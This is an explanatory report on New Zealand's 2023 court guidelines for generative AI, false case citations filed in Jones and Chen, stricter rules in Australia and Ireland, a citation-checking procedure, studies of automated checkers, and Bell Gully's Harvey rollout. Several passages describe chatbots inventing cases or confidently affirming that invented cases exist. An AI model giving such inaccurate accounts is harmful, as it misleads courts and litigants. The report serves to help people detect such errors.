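The Law Society's view is that a lawyer who files false citations, even inadvertently, risks breaching rule 3, which requires competence, and rule 10.9, which forbids misleading or deceptive conduct. For example, if a junior solicitor copies citations to nonexistent cases from a chatbot into submissions, and the owner of the firm files the submissions without reading them, both may have breached these rules even though neither meant to mislead anyone.

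Rules 11 and 11.1 also require a lawyer who practises on their own account to manage and supervise the practice properly. Letting staff use AI unmonitored may breach both rules, even if every citation turns out to be real.

Rule 13.1 imposes an absolute duty of honesty to the court. The owner would clearly breach it if the other side reported that it could not find two of the cases and the owner then assured the judge that they were genuine, knowing they were not. It is less certain whether the original, innocent filing also breached the rule. A complainant could rely on the word "absolute" to argue that it did, but the Law Society mentions only rules 3 and 10.9 when it discusses inadvertent errors.

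The Law Society tells lawyers to treat AI output like an assistant's work and, at a minimum, to have a human independently check any citations. It also says that decision-makers have so far taken "an educative approach" while litigants and lawyers adapt, but may move towards enforcement as courts and regulators overseas have done. The statement is undated and does not mention *Jones* or *Chen*. The Supreme Court's reference to costs sanctions in *Chen* is a step towards the enforcement the Law Society said might come.

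The New Zealand Bar Association takes a similar view in an article telling barristers that AI does not dilute their obligations and "if anything, it sharpens them". The article ends with a notice that AI produced it and staff reviewed it, which is more disclosure than the Guidelines normally require in a court document.

### Where the 2023 text has aged

The Guidelines use ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard as examples. Bing Chat is now Microsoft Copilot, and Bard is now Google Gemini. The old names do little harm, but some of the Guidelines' older statements about the technology could mislead a reader.

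One warning is that chatbots "are not search engines". In 2023 this was useful to people who typed in a legal question and expected the answer to come from a database. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and search engines display AI-written answers above their results, the kind that Sarah Forey said she might have relied on in *Ayinde*. A link does not prove that the case behind it supports the point, or that the chatbot described the case correctly, but a litigant whose chatbot supplies links could reasonably think the warning is about an older product.

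Non-lawyers also read that chatbots cannot "reach logical conclusions, even when given relevant facts", and cannot produce documents that meet New Zealand courts' requirements. The first statement is plainly wrong about current models, and the second is at best doubtful. A reader who spots these errors may also dismiss the warning about invented cases, which is still correct.

The lawyers' version of the Guidelines says firms "may have" confidential in-house chatbots in future, and that its advice on private information may then be less relevant. Firms such as Bell Gully have since bought legal AI tools. These firms must still obey the law on privilege, suppression and publication, but the Guidelines do not help them decide whether a tool is secure enough for a client's file.

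On 25 July 2026 the Courts of New Zealand website still offered the 7 December 2023 versions of the guidelines on generative AI, and no later version has been found. On 12 August the judiciary replaced its 2009 etiquette guidelines for counsel (Courts of New Zealand, *Updated Courtroom Conduct Guidelines published*, 2026). The new *Guidelines for Courtroom Conduct for Counsel* (2026) mention AI only twice. Paragraph 21 bans sound recording in the courtroom, including for AI notetaking, and paragraph 23 refers counsel to the existing guidelines on generative AI. The senior judges who endorsed the document evidently still regard the 2023 text as current.

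### Stricter rules in Australia and Ireland

New South Wales acted early and went furthest. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 has applied since 3 February 2025, and the District Court adopted it in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). An author who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions must confirm in them that every authority cited exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case, and must do the same for references to the evidence. The author cannot rely solely on an AI tool for the check.

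The rules are stricter for evidence. Nobody may use generative AI to write the content of an affidavit or witness statement, and the document must state that nobody did. An expert generally needs the court's permission before using AI to draft a report. The practice note is, however, more permissive about confidentiality than New Zealand's general rule. Lawyers may put even suppressed material into an AI program if they are satisfied that the material will stay in a controlled environment, be used only for that case and not be used to train any model.

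These rules may change. In November 2025 the state's Chief Justice invited the profession to comment on the practice note (Bell, 2025, *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*). UNSW's list of Australian court rules, *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), still showed the note as under review in June 2026.

The Federal Court of Australia chose a lighter approach in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), issued on 16 April. Some court documents must name the person responsible for preparing them. If that person used AI, the Court expects them to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the point, that the evidence cited is real, and that any chronology is accurate. They do not have to say so in the document. The Court does require disclosure for some evidence, such as when AI analysed information a witness relies on. Anyone involved should also be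 able to tell the Court what tool they used, how and why.

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued its practice note on 14 May. It requires "meaningful human control" over checking and prohibits using one AI tool to confirm another's output, although users may read an original judgment stored in an AI tool. If a judge asks, litigants must be able to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how they checked them. Confidential material should never go into public tools, and users of closed tools must first review the contract or privacy settings. New Zealand's Guidelines don't distinguish between the two. Victoria previously had only guidelines. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026) explains that judges may now consider a failure to comply when managing a case or awarding costs.

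In Ireland, the President of the High Court issued Practice Direction HC142 on 29 July 2026, effective from 1 September. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), the direction follows most of the guidelines in an earlier Court of Appeal judgment, *Guerin v O'Doherty*, but does not require disclosure of AI use in every case. Litigants without lawyers have the same duties of accuracy and candour as everyone else. Witnesses must declare that AI did not generate the substance of their affidavits, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence (as quoted in DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142*, 2026). Using AI for formatting or spell-checking does not count as generating substance.

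Under HC142, a party who doubts a citation should raise it with the other side first, and go to the court only if there is no proper answer within a reasonable time. A party who finds a mistake in their own document must tell everyone without delay, file a corrected version and normally pay the costs. Arthur Cox's *Responsible use of Gen AI in court documents* (2026) notes that a judge may disregard a document that breaks the rules or strike out the claim.

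| Court | Must a party volunteer that it used AI? | Must submissions state that the citations are real? | Rule for witness evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand courts | No | No | No declaration about AI |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | In effect yes, through the statement about citations | Yes, if AI helped prepare them | Must state that AI did not generate the content |
| Federal Court of Australia | Only for some evidence | No, but the responsible person should have confirmed them | Must disclose specified uses at the start of the document |
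| Supreme Court of Victoria | No | No, but the filer must be able to explain the checks | Must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words |
| High Court of Ireland | No, except for experts | No, but the filer must verify them | Must declare that AI did not generate the substance |

New Zealand's approach to disclosure of AI use is not unusual. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* groups it with Singapore and several Canadian provinces. By contrast, the Federal Court of Canada and some United States judges require a declaration from anyone who used AI.

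New Zealand differs more in the rules surrounding the duty to check. Its Guidelines do not require litigants to record or explain their checks. They also set no rules for affidavits and do not warn of any penalty in court. Until *Jones*, a self-represented litigant could have read the Guidelines in full without learning that citing an invented case might have legal consequences.

### Should New Zealand follow?

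The best-known criticism came in April 2025, ten months before *Jones*. In RNZ's *Legal scholar concerned about use of artificial intelligence in court* (2025), Matt Bartlett of the University of Auckland's law school called the Guidelines "laissez-faire" and asked whether New Zealand needed stricter rules. He was responding to *Wikeley*, in which the litigant withdrew his memorandum after the other side's lawyer noticed the invented cases. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in a footnote, which Thomson Reuters reproduces, mentioning the Guidelines and adding that "no further comment is necessary".

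"Laissez-faire" is a fair description of that response, but it fits the Guidelines less well because the duty to check is as broad in New Zealand as anywhere. Bartlett's criticism is stronger as a criticism of enforcement. The Supreme Court has since issued a warning, but nobody has added a procedure that would make a litigant check before filing.

The judiciary argues for a light touch partly on the grounds of access to justice. When the Guidelines came out, Dame Helen Winkelmann said that responsible use of generative AI could make legal information "more accessible to non-lawyers". A litigant who cannot afford a lawyer may get a clearer chronology or a more readable argument from a chatbot. More forms and declarations could discourage that person, or lead a registry to reject their documents over a missing sentence.

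The judiciary also relies on existing duties, an approach that has some support abroad. England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers should declare they had not used AI to prepare trial witness statements. But the council saw no need for a declaration on other documents that name the lawyer taking professional responsibility, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. McCann FitzGerald reports that a June update found strong consensus that existing professional rules were enough. In mid-November the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* page still listed only the interim report.

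That reasoning is hard to apply to New Zealand's best-known cases. The English working group was asked about lawyers, who answer to a regulator and can lose their licence. The litigants in *Wikeley*, *Jones* and *Chen* had no regulator or licence. Existing professional duties may well be enough to make a barrister check a citation, but they do not bind self-represented litigants.

Stricter rules will prevent few false citations if people don't know about them, whatever the penalties. In a survey cited by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, only 29.1 per cent of Victorian lawyers had read the court guidelines on AI. The figure for lay people is presumably lower.

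It is also unclear whether disclosure helps. A statement that "AI assisted with this document" does not show a judge whether the cases exist, and it does not distinguish someone who used AI to tidy their grammar from someone who asked it for ten precedents. Hall & Wilcox report that the Victorian Commission concluded disclosure is "less meaningful than checking accuracy". In Australia, the Law Society of South Australia favoured mandatory disclosure, while its Western Australian counterpart opposed it.

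The New South Wales statement about citations is a better idea because it deals directly with false citations. Mr Jones would have had to write in his own submissions that his authorities existed and were accurate. Some litigants would check before signing, and those who didn't would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake if later accused of contempt. But the requirement applies only to authors who used AI, so it misses anyone who hides that use or does not recognise an AI summary.

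A New Zealand version could avoid this by applying to all submissions, however they were prepared. One line on the filing form would be enough, and lawyers and lay people could both sign it: "I have opened each case cited and confirmed that it supports the point." That line would also match the scope of the Supreme Court's warning. The Federal Court of Canada said it applied its AI notice to both groups for fairness, and most of the Victorian courts that the Commission consulted also wanted equal treatment.

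No published study appears to show whether such a line would work. One way to test it would be to take a random sample of submissions from before and after a rule began, look up every citation, and record how many were false. This would be better than counting reported incidents, which could rise even if the rule worked, because a court that looks harder will find more false citations. New South Wales could compare filings from before and after February 2025, and Ireland could do the same for September 2026. New Zealand filings from the same months would help show how much of any change came from better chatbots or greater public awareness.

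The results would need to separate lawyers from self-represented litigants. If false citations fell just as fast in New Zealand as in New South Wales, the judiciary would have good reason to leave its rules unchanged. A much larger fall among self-represented litigants in New South Wales would support Bartlett.

The other half of the evidence concerns harm to lay litigants, meaning how many had documents rejected, gave up, or stopped using a tool that had been helping them. Registries could record the rejections, but finding the people who gave up would take interviews, and community law centres would be an obvious place to start.

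## How to check a citation before filing

To check a citation, a person has to open the judgment in a legal database, compare the whole reference with it, and read the paragraph they rely on. Searching for the name or the number is not enough, because for five of the six false citations the Supreme Court listed in *Jones* and *Chen*, at least one of those two searches leads to a real case.

### The procedure

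1. List every authority in the document, including the footnotes, and write beside each one the point it supports. Include cases from old memos and textbooks, because a false citation is false wherever it came from.
2. Find each case in a database run by a court, a legal publisher or a legal information institute. An AI answer at the top of a search page does not count. In *Pasuengos*, an Australian migration case summarised in the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*, lawyers filed three nonexistent authorities after relying on an AI-assisted Google search.
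3. Compare the parties, year, court and number with the first page of the judgment. All four must belong to the same judgment.
4. Read the cited paragraph and the ones around it. Judges often set out a party's argument before rejecting it, so a sentence lifted from the wrong place can say the opposite of what the court decided.
5. Decide whether the paragraph supports the point written down in step 1. If it supports something narrower, change the submission.
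6. Compare every quotation with the judgment word for word.
7. Check that the case is still good law, meaning that no later court has reversed or overruled it.
8. Record who checked the case, when, in which database and at which paragraph, and keep a copy of the judgment.

Following the steps in this order saves time, because nobody needs to read a case that fails at step 3. In the United Kingdom, the Upper Tribunal now requires immigration lawyers to sign a confirmation covering much of this: that each authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the proposition.

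Step 7 requires a citator, an index of how later courts have treated a case. Thompson's *Using Case Citators* describes the three main ones in New Zealand: CaseBase (on Lexis Advance), KeyCite (on Westlaw New Zealand) and LawCite (free, on NZLII). The two paid citators put a coloured symbol beside each case. Red means a court has reversed, overruled or disapproved the decision on at least one point of law, which may not be the point the litigant needs, so Thompson advises also reading the notes behind the symbol.

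*Huata v Prebble*, a dispute about removing a member of Parliament, shows why it matters to check whether a decision was appealed. The Court of Appeal's decision of July 2004 is reported at [2004] 3 NZLR 359. Courts of New Zealand's *Richard Prebble and Ken Shirley v Donna Awatere Huata* records that the Supreme Court allowed an appeal four months later. A litigant could cite the Court of Appeal's decision with the right name and page and an exact quotation, and still be wrong about the law.

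### Where to find New Zealand cases

Free online sources cover the senior courts well for roughly the last twenty years. The Courts of New Zealand website has every Supreme Court judgment. For the Court of Appeal and High Court, the best free source is usually the Ministry of Justice's Judicial Decisions Online. NZLII, the New Zealand Legal Information Institute, goes back much further, but *Tools for Legal Research* (Doughty and Buller, 2025) calls its collection "extensive but incomplete".

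| Source | Cost | New Zealand cases |
|---|---|---|
| Courts of New Zealand website | Free | All Supreme Court judgments; judgments of public interest from the Court of Appeal and High Court for 90 days |
| Judicial Decisions Online | Free | All Supreme Court judgments; most from the Court of Appeal since 2003 and the High Court since 2005; some District Court judgments |
| NZLII | Free | Supreme Court from 2004, Court of Appeal from 1888 and High Court from 1847, with gaps in the early years; many tribunals |
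| *New Zealand Law Reports* website | Pay per case | Official reports of selected senior court decisions, including every Supreme Court decision |
| Westlaw New Zealand | Subscription | Large case collection, with the KeyCite citator |
| Lexis Advance / Lexis+ | Subscription | Large case collection, with the CaseBase citator |
| vLex New Zealand | Subscription | Supreme Court from 2004, Court of Appeal from 2003, High Court from 2005, some tribunals |

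The dates for NZLII come from Access to Law's *NZLII*. The New Zealand Law Society's *Free legal resources* gives 2003, not 2005, as the starting year for High Court decisions on Judicial Decisions Online, so it is worth searching there for a case from 2003 or 2004. The Ministry of Justice waits at least three days before adding a judgment. The authenticated copy on the court's own file prevails over the online one.

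A paid subscription does not always give access to older cases than the free government database does. According to *An extensive collection of legal information from New Zealand*, published by vLex, vLex's senior court coverage starts in the same years. Publishers hold different sets of reported cases, so a case missing from one paid service may be on another. A subscription does reliably add commentary and, on Westlaw and Lexis, a citator with coloured symbols.

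What a failed search means depends on the court. If a 2023 Supreme Court judgment is not on the Court's own list, it almost certainly does not exist. But a missing District Court decision may be real, because that court handles about 200,000 matters a year and publishes only a sample of its decisions. Family Court judgments are harder to find because many use pseudonyms, and the District Court of New Zealand recommends against searching for them by party name.

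AustLII's *Neutral Citation* rules give the year each court adopted neutral citations: 2005 for the Supreme Court, 2007 for the Court of Appeal, 2012 for the High Court and 2015 for the District Court. A High Court neutral citation from 2009 is therefore suspicious, but not necessarily invented, because NZLII has given some judgments its own numbers in a similar format. Even the Courts of New Zealand website lists the 2004 decision in *Huata v Prebble* as [2004] NZCA 147, three years before the Court of Appeal adopted the system.

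Lawyers can also pay the Law Society Library to check a citation. The New Zealand Law Society's *Briefing the library team* asks lawyers to give the full citation and to say if they suspect AI produced it. The Society's *Library charges* lists fees, from 1 July 2026, of $14 to check a partial or incorrect citation and $23 to supply a document, both before GST. However, the Society's notice about fake cases refers to "research charges" for citation checking, and ordinary research costs $50 per quarter of an hour, so it is worth asking for a price before sending a long list.

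### The false citations in *Jones* and *Chen*

The Supreme Court of New Zealand gave three examples in a footnote to each judgment.

| False citation | Search by name alone | Search by reference alone | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teddy v Police* [2015] NZSC 62 | The real *Teddy*, [2015] NZSC 6 | A different case | 3 |
| *Baird v R* [2013] NZSC 120 | A real *Baird* | A different case | 3 |
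| *Awatere Huata v Prebble* [2002] 3 NZLR 827 | The real case, [2005] 1 NZLR 289 | A different case | 3 |
| *Peterson v Forbes* 1997 2 NZLR 216 (CA) | Nothing | No such case; the closest starts at page 214 | 2 |
| *Vélez v Ticketmaster NZ Limited* 2023 NZSC 113 | Nothing | *Yan v Mainzeal* | 2 or 3 |
| *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte* [2012] NZCA 226 | The real case | The same real case | 4 and 5 |

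The *Teddy* citation looks like a typing error, since the false number has only one extra digit. Correcting it would not have helped Mr Jones, because he was arguing about a Family Court hearing and the real case was about whether police could stop New Zealand ships and arrest people on them outside the country. Anyone who corrects a reference at step 3 therefore still has to read the case.

A name search can also miss a real case. The official Courts of New Zealand page for this one is titled *Elvis Heremia Teddy v New Zealand Poice*, which misspells "Police", so a search for the correct name could return nothing. Mr Jones's own litigation is called *Jones v Whangārei Family Court* in the Court of Appeal but *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* in the Supreme Court. It is safer to search for one distinctive surname and then compare the number.

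*Peterson v Forbes* is the hardest to rule out for free. A 1997 case is too old for Judicial Decisions Online, and NZLII might not have it. Checking the printed volume of the *New Zealand Law Reports* settles the question. The closest case there is *Tui Food Ltd v New Zealand Milk Corp Ltd*, a High Court decision about passing off, which means selling goods as if they were another trader's. Even without the volume, the year was a clue, because Ms Chen cited the case on the approach to the Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Act, which Parliament passed in 2003. A 1997 judgment could at most have dealt with earlier legislation.

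*Vélez* is easier to check, because the Supreme Court's judgments are all online. But searching only for the citation number can mislead, because it brings up a genuine commercial judgment from the right court and year, *Yan v Mainzeal Property and Construction Limited* (2023). The court's summary shows that *Yan* is about company directors' duties, while Ms Chen had cited *Vélez* on when a statute makes a contract unenforceable.

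Reading a page or two of *Dorchester* would have exposed a problem that checking the citation details would not. The name, year, court and number are all correct, and the Supreme Court refused leave to appeal, so that appeal did not change the decision. The finance company's name also suggests a case about lending. Ms Chen cited the case on oppressive lending, but it was about interpreting a contract. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Dorchester Finance Limited v Deloitte & Perpetual Trust Limited*, the argument was over a "limit on action" clause and whether it extinguished the underlying debt.

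### Why the chatbot cannot confirm its own citation

A chatbot without access to a case database answers "Is this case real?" the same way it produced the citation, by predicting plausible words. With the invented case already in the conversation, the reply can easily be a confident "yes", complete with a judge and a date, but it is not evidence that the case exists. The English judges in *Ayinde* considered a similar check, in which the user asks the AI to point out weaknesses in its own answer. According to the New Zealand Law Society's summary, this does not remove a lawyer's duty to check authoritative sources.

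A "no" is more useful, because the person loses nothing by treating the case as doubtful and looking it up. A chatbot that searches the web may also find a link to the judgment. The person can then check the citation by reading the judgment itself, but not by relying on the chatbot's summary. Legal AI products that search case databases also make mistakes.

### What automated checkers catch and miss

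Software can do part of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports the most relevant test, in which five AI models with search tools looked for false citations in 1,300 excerpts. A thousand came from American appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

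The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, found 84.4 per cent of the errors. It was good at spotting nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misstated holdings, but only 52.8 per cent of references to the wrong page. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0 per cent. If both scores cover the same citations, only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. Some of the failures occurred because the system had no access to certain cases or page numbers.

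*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave each model the text of the cited case or page, so access was not a problem. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in the opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in the briefs. The models tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the point. These scores are somewhat noisy, because legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the test's labels only 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

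Models that catch more citation errors can also raise more false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of sound citations but caught 36.5 per cent of citations to the wrong page. GPT-4o caught 60.6 per cent but wrongly flagged 34.9 per cent of sound citations, or about seven in a document with 20 of them. Telling the models specifically to check the cited page increased both the errors they caught and their false alarms.

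*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) tested several academic citation checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker and CheckIfExist found more of the bad references than HalluCiteChecker did, but they also flagged many good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms.

Published accuracy figures also depend on what counts as an error. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared 20 configurations of academic checkers. When its researchers stopped counting wrong details in references to real works, 12 of the 20 changed rank. When they treated flags on such references as mistakes by the tool, 16 changed rank and a different tool came first. For a New Zealand court, wrong details should count as errors. The Supreme Court requires authorities to be "correctly cited" as well as genuine, so a tool that accepts *Teddy v Police* merely because the case exists is inadequate.

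Most of the errors in *Jones* and *Chen* are of a kind these systems catch easily if they can access the case. They would probably catch the citation of *Dorchester*, since the whole judgment is on another subject. A checker is therefore worth running as an extra step, particularly on a long document. It should not replace reading the cases, because of the wrong-page results and because none of these studies tested New Zealand cases. Newer models may well do better than the ones tested.

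### The odds of a false citation getting through

Even a low error rate adds up over many citations. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of a chatbot's citations are false and that errors are independent. The chance that a document with 20 citations contains at least one false one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If someone checks the citations and catches nine in ten of the false ones, the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4 per cent.

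Two per cent is within the range researchers have measured. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft American legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The rate of false ones fell from about 25 per cent in early models to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. Under the same assumptions, a document with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing a false one at the mid-2024 rate and a 74 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The study counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names as false, so it would not have counted an error like *Dorchester*.

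In practice errors probably cluster, as they did in Mr Al-Haroun's case in England. One bad chatbot session can produce several false citations. Suppose an average of 2 per cent of citations are still false, but they always come in groups of four. Then only one 20-citation document in ten contains any. A check that catches each false citation nine times in ten will miss at least one of the four in about 34 per cent of those documents, so about 3.4 per cent of all documents are still filed with a false citation. If the checker instead misses either all four or none, perhaps by trusting the same bad source throughout, 1 per cent of all documents are filed with false citations, but each contains all four.

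Clustering matters most after someone finds the first false citation. If errors are independent, finding one doesn't change the chance that any of the other 19 is false. In the clustered example, three of those 19 are also false, so each has about a 16 per cent chance of being false. Anyone who finds one invented case should therefore recheck everything from the same source.

### Checking without a paid database

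Most recent decisions of the senior courts are free to read, so self-represented litigants can check those citations themselves. Rainey Collins notes that these litigants usually have no access to the subscription databases and so "cannot verify" what a chatbot gives them, but that is truer of older cases and District Court decisions than of recent senior court ones. They can't use the Law Society Library either, because under the New Zealand Law Society's *Library policies and protocols* it serves lawyers, certain associate members, judges, Ministry of Justice staff and university law faculties.

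The bigger burden is time. At 15 minutes a case, which is optimistic for someone who has never read a judgment, checking 20 citations takes five hours. The New Zealand Law Reports version of *Awatere Huata v Prebble* (2005) costs $30 to buy, so 20 reports at that price would cost $600.

The simplest solution is to cite fewer cases, since few self-represented litigants need 20 authorities. At the very least, a litigant should delete any citation to a judgment they have not opened and read. They can do most of the checking for free by finding the case on Judicial Decisions Online, comparing the reference, reading the relevant paragraph and saving the PDF.

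For step 7, the LawCite link on NZLII lists later cases that refer to a judgment. Using it takes more work than checking a coloured flag, because the litigant has to open the later cases to see how they treated the judgment. For a Court of Appeal decision from 2004 or later, it makes sense to search the Supreme Court's website for the parties' surnames first. That search would show that the Supreme Court reversed *Huata v Prebble* and refused leave in *Dorchester*.

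If an important case is too old to find for free, a recent judgment may discuss it. The litigant can then cite the recent judgment for what it says about the old case, without implying that they have read the old case itself. Otherwise they can buy the report of the old case or ask for help at Community Law. *Resources for researching New Zealand law*, a page from the country's law librarians (NZLLA), refers members of the public there.

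## Running a legal AI tool across a law firm: Bell Gully and Harvey

A large law firm can afford an AI tool that searches legal databases before it answers, which few self-represented litigants can. Such a tool should invent fewer cases than a chatbot without a database, but it can still cite a real case for something that is not in it, so someone still has to open every case. In April and May 2026 it emerged that two large overseas firms had skipped that step, although both had written policies requiring it. Bell Gully's agreement with Harvey was sensible, but there is little reason to call it prescient.

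### What Bell Gully announced

On 23 July 2025 Bell Gully (2025) announced that it was the first large New Zealand firm to sign an agreement to roll out Harvey to all its lawyers. Harvey would store documents securely for large projects, help with legal research using public and proprietary databases, and support complex legal work. The firm called "responsible, appropriate and secure use" a key focus and promised to maintain the highest standards of confidentiality, ethics and quality of advice, but it did not say who would check the output.

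The announcement describes a plan in which Bell Gully "will deploy" Harvey and the tool "will be made available to our team of over 200 lawyers". LawFuel reported that the firm had already become the first to roll Harvey out to its whole team. That may well have been true by June 2026, but nothing published confirms it.

The business publication NBR profiled the firm nineteen days after the announcement. McNicol (2025), in *The Lawyers 2025*, called Bell Gully "all in on AI" and listed 198 lawyers, close to the firm's own figure. No count has been found of how many of them use Harvey or what they use it for.

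Some firms publish such figures. Maddocks, an Australian firm, tried Harvey in 13 practice teams before buying it for the whole firm, and reported that 70 per cent of the lawyers ran queries daily. That is good evidence that lawyers used the tool, though it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

A second New Zealand firm, Wynn Williams (2026), announced its adoption of Harvey on 5 March 2026, three weeks after *Jones*. Unlike Bell Gully's announcement, it includes a rule that qualified lawyers review all outputs. In NZ Lawyer's *Managing partner Ash Hill discusses Wynn Williams' approach to AI adoption*, Hill says that a lawyer must verify every output "before it goes out". Hill credits Harvey with some built-in safeguards but puts more weight on training and "healthy scepticism".

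### How a legal AI platform produces an answer

These platforms use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Harvey's *Regional Knowledge Sources Overview*, last updated in January 2026, shows what the lawyer does. The steps in between are common to most such tools.

1. The lawyer selects up to two sources, such as New Zealand court decisions, and types a question.
2. The platform searches those sources for relevant passages, either by matching words or by comparing meanings.
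3. It adds the passages it finds to the question and gives both to a language model.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, with citations.
5. The lawyer holds the cursor over a citation to preview the source, or opens the source in full.

A basic chatbot performs only the fourth step and has no passages to work from, which is a particular handicap for case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and precedents that AI models mentioned in their exam answers. The models got 66.9 per cent of the precedents wrong but only 14.8 per cent of the laws. Every model's error rate fell when the prompt included the relevant legal text.

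Many general chatbots now search the web too, so the practical difference between them and legal AI tools is increasingly what each searches and how easily a lawyer can open the results.

| Kind of error | New Zealand example | Effect of a tool tied to a case database |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Vélez v Ticketmaster* | Largely prevented, because there is no document to link to |
| Real name, wrong reference | *Teddy v Police* | Largely prevented if the tool copies the reference from the database |
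| Real case, wrong point | *Dorchester Finance v Deloitte* | Survives, because the link opens a genuine judgment |
| Real case, since reversed | *Huata v Prebble* in the Court of Appeal | Survives unless the tool also has a citator |
| Invented quotation | None among the Supreme Court's examples | Less likely, but still possible |

The third row matters most because Mr Jones had cited four genuine cases for propositions not found in them. A search for cases on oppressive lending could easily return *Dorchester*, a dispute involving a finance company, and the model could then describe it as a lending case. The lawyer would see a correct name, a correct number and a working link, so the citation would look checked even though nobody had read the judgment.

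LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* gives an example from 2024. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the publisher LexisNexis, presented a rule from an American case as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The search had found a relevant document, but the model reversed its effect.

Retrieval does not rule out invention either. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a defence lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI platform from the owner of Westlaw, to prepare two briefs for the Sixth Circuit, an American appeal court. The briefs misrepresented case law and contained quotations found in no legal authority, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026).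 Checking the briefs against their sources would have revealed the errors before the court found them.

### What New Zealand case law Harvey can reach

Harvey offers New Zealand court decisions through two sources, and neither comes with a published list of courts and years.

One is a free public source that covers bills, statutes and court decisions. In January 2026 Harvey still labelled it "early access", its term for a beta version, and a firm's administrator might have had to switch it on. The page gives the cases' source only as "NZ Courts". If that means the Courts of New Zealand website, Harvey would have few decisions from courts below the Supreme Court, because the site keeps their judgments only briefly. Judicial Decisions Online would be a much better source.

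The other comes from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. Harvey's *Wolters Kluwer New Zealand Knowledge Source* (2026) announced it on 15 April 2026, almost nine months after the Bell Gully agreement. It contains legislation, case law and regulatory material. The announcement gives business law, employment, property, insurance and trusts as examples of the areas covered. Family law, the subject of *Jones*, and criminal law are not among the examples. Every user has the source by default but must select it for each piece of work, and Harvey's *New Zealand Wolters Kluwer* tells lawyers who combine several sources to confirm that they have selected it. A lawyer who forgets to select it may get a fluent answer based on another country's law.

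Two important collections appear to be missing from Harvey. Harvey's *Knowledge Sources* lists Wolters Kluwer as its only source from a New Zealand legal publisher. A rival publisher, LexisNexis, sells the *New Zealand Law Reports*, the country's only authorised series, with cases from 1880 onwards (LexisNexis, *New Zealand Law Reports*). LexisNexis formed an alliance with Harvey in June 2025, but the content it announced was American: case law, statutes and the Shepard's citator (LexisNexis, 2025).

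The other gap is NZLII, the free collection with the deepest historical coverage. NZLII forbids any AI system to use its material, including for retrieval, without a signed agreement. The ban also covers documents downloaded by hand. A lawyer who saves a judgment from NZLII and uploads it to Harvey for a summary would probably break that policy, and should get the judgment from Judicial Decisions Online instead.

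A failed search in Harvey is very weak evidence that a New Zealand case doesn't exist, especially an old one. Harvey's pages don't list a New Zealand citator, so lawyers still need a separate one.

### What independent tests have found

No independent test of Harvey on New Zealand law appears to exist, so the evidence has to come from other tools and other countries.

The best comparison of products is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, an evaluation company. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law and model answers to them. Vals AI put the questions to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

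The legal tools scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80. The markers could give partial credit, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that exactly one answer in five was wrong, but it leaves plenty of room for error in a document bound for court. For citing valid and relevant sources, the legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers scored 69. The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their shorter answers left out points the markers expected.

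The result is limited evidence about Harvey, which was not among the products tested. Companies could also withdraw before publication, so weaker products may be missing. Harvey had come top in Vals AI's earlier study of February 2025, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. But LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists that study's tasks, which included summarising documents and building chronologies but not case law research. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that legal research became relevant to Harvey only after the LexisNexis deal.

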